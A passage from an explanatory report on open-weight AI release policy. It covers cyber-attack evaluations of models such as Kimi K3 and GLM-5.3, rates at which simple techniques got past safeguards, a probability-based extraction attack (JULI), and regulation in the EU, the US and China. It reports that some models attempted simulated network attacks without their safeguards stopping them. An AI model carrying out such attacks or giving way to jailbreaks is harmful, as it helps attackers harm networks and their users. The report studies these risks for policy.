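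In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 exploit-building tasks, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, while the strongest US models did so on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

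GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap further. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to trusted users because of its hacking skills. By Vonk's account, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for a web browser component in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. This difference is small enough to be chance. On a second set of tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 never succeeded.

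Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same ones failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But other tests also found the model unusually capable, and CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

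For a release decision, the capability results matter more than the bypass rates. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, so it matters little whether a simple technique gets past them 64% or 100% of the time. Better refusals would mainly help against misuse by people who use the model through a hosted service or lack the skill to find a version with the safeguards removed.

### The arguments over release

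Some people argue that developers should be free to publish weights unless there is evidence of marginal risk. Withholding a model certainly deprives the people who would have used it, but it prevents harm only if attackers cannot get similar help elsewhere. The gpt-oss comparison supports this reasoning for models that resemble ones already available. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a related argument about GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert said nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model more than a month after its release, which he thinks weakens the case for banning open models.

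A month is a short time, though, and victims often don't know or disclose which tools an attacker used. The House committees cite public reports that someone breached several South Korean banks in September and October 2026 with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model. This suggests that criminals do use open models, but it doesn't show that the attacker needed one, since a closed model or ordinary hacking software might also have worked. Evidence of marginal risk will often be this ambiguous, so the decision to release weights depends heavily on who has the burden of proof.

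Others would set a limit on capability and publish only models that stay below it, regardless of what is already available. This prevents many small increases in capability from adding up to a large one. A developer can also set the limit before it has a finished model and a commercial reason to release it. OpenAI partly followed this approach. It treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology, and published gpt-oss only after concluding that gpt-oss was below that level.

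A limit has less effect when only some developers observe it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, and about five months later Fasano and colleagues found similar skills in a model that anyone could download. The restriction still gave defenders that time, and trusted users of Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A limit also needs a reliable test, and METR's review shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell where a company has set the limit.

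Extra time is also the best argument for staged release, in which a developer gives selected users hosted access before publishing the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that recent open models performed like closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, a gap that was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. A developer close to the frontier can lengthen the gap by delaying the release of its weights.

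Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners evaluated the model during that time. Two weeks may be enough to discover that a model is more dangerous than expected, but not for organizations around the world to find and fix the flaws it can exploit. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead required registration for access to their most capable hacking models, with no planned end.

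The case for open release as a public good is that it has benefits hosted access cannot fully provide. AISI lists several. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to a particular task and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or withdraw it. Researchers can examine the weights, and most of the experiments on steering and its defences needed open models. Open models can also be much cheaper, for attackers as well as defenders. AISI estimates that one long run of a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the Claude models that performed similarly.

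The argument for releasing weights is also political. If only a few companies control the best models, they also control who may use them and for what. Open models give smaller companies and other countries an alternative. This argument is strongest for general-purpose abilities and weakest for specialized dangerous ones, because most users would lose little if a developer removed detailed knowledge of weapons before release. Hacking ability is harder to remove without losing useful skills, since a model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws is usually also good at exploiting them.

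Much of the disagreement is about whether another developer will soon publish an equally capable model, in which case withholding the weights only delays access. People also disagree about whether defenders can use new abilities as quickly as attackers can. Both answers depend on the kind of risk. A company can fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, but most biological threats have no comparable fix, so a delay of a few months helps more in cybersecurity than in biology.

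### What laws and official reports say

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights then. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. This was close to the marginal-risk position. The models it considered were far less capable than those of 2026, so its assessment of the evidence is now mainly of historical interest.

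The EU AI Act, also from 2024, does not forbid developers to publish weights. It gives open-source models lighter documentation duties unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Companies that sign a voluntary 2025 code of practice, which adds detail to these duties, agree to use safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, and to take account of how they release the model. A developer of open weights would find it hard to provide such safeguards with the defences tested so far.

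The November 2026 House report is about which open models Americans use rather than whether American developers should release their own. The Republican chairs of the two committees found that US companies were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. They compare this with the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to replace. They argue that an AI model may be even harder to trace because someone can download it, adapt it and build it into another product under a different name.

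*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to build competitive open models of its own. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would also promote American open-source models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The chairs' support for American open models is in some tension with their warning that anyone can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards, which would be just as true of an American model.

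In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data and from AI agents that serve national defence or core government functions, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Developers could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules.

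The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers and simplify licensing for other open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls could therefore affect future releases from companies such as Z.ai without covering models whose weights are already public. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that some transfers have needed advance registration since 16 October.

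The Chinese draft comes closest to separating levels of access. It covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through a programming interface, so it distinguishes holding a model from using it as a service. It would treat an interface that returns only text the same as one that returns log-probabilities and accepts logit bias. The EU's rules depend on the model's abilities and on whether its weights are public, and they also have no separate category for access to token probabilities. The House chairs' concern about safeguards is likewise about public weights.

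This is reasonable for open models, where access to the probabilities comes with the weights. For hosted models, it leaves the provider with the important choice of whether to expose them. JULI drew more harmful detail from Gemini 2.5 Pro than a text-only attack did because Google's interface gave access to token probabilities as well as text. A regulator that asked only whether a model was open or closed would miss that difference.

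### Testing before an irreversible release

A developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a mistake in testing does more damage in an open release than in a hosted service, and the damage lasts as long as people keep the model. This is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence before publishing weights than before hosting a model, even when the two models have identical scores.

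Small tests give only limited evidence of that kind. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome on any of the 41 exploit-building tasks, but if those tasks were a random sample of similar ones, its true success rate could still be about 7%. Its single success in ten simulated network attacks is also more worrying than it sounds, because someone with the weights can try as often as their computing resources allow. At a success rate of 10% per attempt, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success.

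Repeated failure matters outside a laboratory. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. They note that this many attempts may be feasible for an attacker privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. AISI and CAISI's simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it resembles the private search more than the attack on a live system.

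Tests also become outdated, even though the weights stay the same. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models struggled to carry out complex hacking operations from start to finish. Within a year, Kimi K3 had completed a simulated attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Most of that progress came from better models, but better tools and attack methods can also make an old model more useful. A developer should therefore leave a margin between the worst case it can produce today and the level it considers unacceptable.

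Test results can change more when they arrive earlier. CAISI's results on GLM-5.2 came after the model's release, so they could inform defenders and buyers but could not influence the decision to publish. The results on Kimi K3 came four days before the planned release of its weights, which left Moonshot little time to respond. OpenAI gave outside reviewers an early draft of its method and changed some of its tests in response. A developer cannot reverse the decision once the weights are out, so a review would be more useful if it had published thresholds and happened early enough for the developer to delay or cancel the release.
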